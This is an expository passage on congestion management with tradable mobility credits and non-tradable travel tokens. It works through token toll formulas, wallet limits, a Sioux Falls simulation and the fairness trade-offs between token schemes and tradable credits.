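*Evaluating tradable mobility credits for CO2 reduction* (Waldorf, Servatius and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-week trial of MobilityCoins, a proposed credit system covering several modes of transport. City-wide versions have so far only been simulated, such as in the proof of concept in *MobilityCoins* (Servatius, Hörl and Bogenberger, 2025).

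### Tokens that drivers cannot sell

Under tradable credits, people with more money can still buy enough credits to take the fast road every day. *Token Economy for Fair and Efficient Dynamic Resource Allocation in Congestion Games* (Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by banning trade. Drivers earn tokens by taking slow routes and spend them on fast ones, and can only choose a route they have enough tokens for.

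On Pigou's roads, drivers could spend one token to take the narrow road and earn one by taking the wide road. Except for trips covered by any tokens they start with, they then have to take the wide road at least as often as the narrow one. Everyone wants to take the narrow road as often as possible, so each driver uses it half the time, and traffic splits evenly if they do not all take it on the same days.

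The general formula applies to drivers who make the same trip. Write cᵢ for the travel time on route i at the target and c̄ for these drivers' average travel time. The operator also gives each driver a free token from time to time, at an average rate of g per trip. The toll on each used route, in tokens, is

τᵢ = g + α(c̄ − cᵢ),

where α is the number of tokens charged for each unit of time saved. A negative toll means that drivers earn tokens. On unused routes the toll must be at least this high.

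At the target, travel times average c̄, so the second term averages zero and the tolls average g. Drivers as a group therefore spend exactly as many tokens as they earn and receive as gifts combined. Apart from the gift, the toll formula is the earlier average-cost formula with tokens in place of money.

The tolls support the target because no driver can lower their average travel time by departing from it. A driver whose mix of routes has an average travel time of t spends an average of at least g + α(c̄ − t) tokens per trip. Over the long run, nobody can spend more than the g tokens they are given per trip, so t cannot be less than c̄. A driver who follows the target mix averages exactly c̄.

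In the earlier example with routes of 20, 30 and 40 minutes, if the operator charges one token per minute and the gift is negligible, a traveller spends 7 tokens on the fast route, receives 3 on the middle one and receives 13 on the slow one. Five fast trips, three middle trips and two slow trips use 35 tokens and earn 35, and they average 27 minutes, the same as at the target. Thirteen fast trips and seven slow ones also balance and average 27 minutes. The planner does not need to know what a minute is worth in money, because tokens can be spent only on travel.

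### Whole tokens and limited wallets

Tokens come in whole numbers, so the operator has to round the tolls. At 0.1 tokens per minute, the tolls in this example would be 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3, which round to 1, 0 and −1. Drivers who followed the target mix would then spend 0.5 tokens per trip and earn only 0.2, so they would have to take the fast route less often than planned. Rounding changes a toll by at most half a token, so the error becomes unimportant as α grows.

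Larger tolls require a higher wallet limit, because drivers lose any tokens they earn beyond it. With a limit of 10, a driver with no tokens would keep only 10 of the 13 tokens earned on a slow trip. Pedroso and colleagues prove that equilibrium traffic comes as close to the target as the planner wants if α and the limit are both large enough.

A token scheme can't run out of money, but imbalances can build up in drivers' token balances. If all of Pigou's drivers took the wide road on Monday, they would all have enough tokens to take the narrow road on Tuesday and could congest it again. A fixed number of expiring credits would prevent this. Under the token scheme, the planner relies on drivers to adjust over time.

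In the model, each driver follows a rule for choosing a route based on how many tokens they have, such as taking the slow route until they have 7 tokens and then the fast one. Drivers occasionally compare their rule with another and switch if the other does better. Pedroso and colleagues prove that traffic approaches the equilibrium if travel times strictly increase with traffic and drivers change rules much less often than they travel. If drivers only imitate each other, every rule must also have some users at the start.

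The free tokens are included partly to make this proof work. Without them, if all tolls were even, for example, a driver who started with an odd number of tokens would always have an odd number. Occasional free tokens break such patterns, so a driver's long-run average no longer depends on their starting balance.

Pedroso and colleagues simulate about 200,000 drivers on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 76 roads and 117 pairs of origins and destinations. The planner mainly wants to improve the average trip of the worst-off group and gives a small weight to average travel time across all drivers. With tokens, the simulated traffic comes close to the best possible score, while without them the score is about 13 percent worse.

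The simulation shows that whole-number tolls and a finite population worsen the outcome only slightly. It is not evidence of how real drivers would respond, because the simulated drivers behave as the theory assumes. The operator must also know the target and track each driver's route and trip to charge the right toll. This tracking raises the privacy problem that led Stewart and Maher to reject tolls on whole routes.

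### Equal time and urgent trips

On any one day, the best split of traffic on Pigou's roads gives half the drivers twice the travel time of the others. Without money, the slower drivers can't be compensated that day. If drivers take turns, each averages a travel time of 3/4. Money can compensate the slower drivers immediately, but when people value time differently, the same people may take the slow road every day.

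The equality applies only among drivers who make the same trip. Each such group's tolls balance separately, so tokens cannot compensate one group for another's gain. In the two-bridge example, the smaller group's travel time would still rise from 3 to 3.5 minutes. The planner could avoid this only by choosing a different target.

Taking turns can also accommodate urgent trips if everyone has them about equally often. Suppose each of Pigou's drivers has an urgent trip on a random half of days, when they value time at 3 instead of 1. They could earn tokens on other days and spend them on urgent ones. If this worked perfectly, their average cost would be 1.25, compared with 1.5 if they took turns regardless of urgency and 2 with no scheme.

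The wallet limit determines how close they can get. Suppose drivers use the narrow road for urgent trips whenever they have a token, and for calm trips only when their wallet is full. With a limit of five tokens, they lack a token for one urgent trip in ten, and the average cost is 1.30. With a limit of ten, they lack a token for one urgent trip in twenty. Under any limit, a driver who has several urgent trips in a row can run out, and cannot buy a token from a driver who doesn't need it.

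Pedroso and colleagues leave urgency out of their model, but earlier research included it. *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies* (2020) studies drivers whose urgency changes from day to day and proves that fixed token prices can make the optimum the only stable equilibrium. In *CARMA* (2022), commuters bid tokens called karma for access to a fast lane. In simulations, the bidding works almost as well as the best toll on that lane. Pedroso and colleagues object that constant bidding is tiring and leaves drivers unsure whether they will get the fast road.

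No saving rule can help people who are always in a greater hurry than others. If half of Pigou's drivers always value time at 3 and the other half at 1, a ban on trade makes both groups worse off than they would be with credits at a price of 1:

| | Travel time, hurried and patient | Cost to a hurried driver | Cost to a patient driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 1 and 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tokens without trade | 0.75 and 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
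| Tradable credits | 0.5 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The patient drivers would rather sell their turns on the narrow road than use them. If they are patient because they are poor, the ban on selling gives them equal travel time but keeps them from getting money they would have preferred. The fairness argument for tokens therefore depends on treating equal access to the road as valuable in itself, even when the people it is meant to protect would rather sell it.
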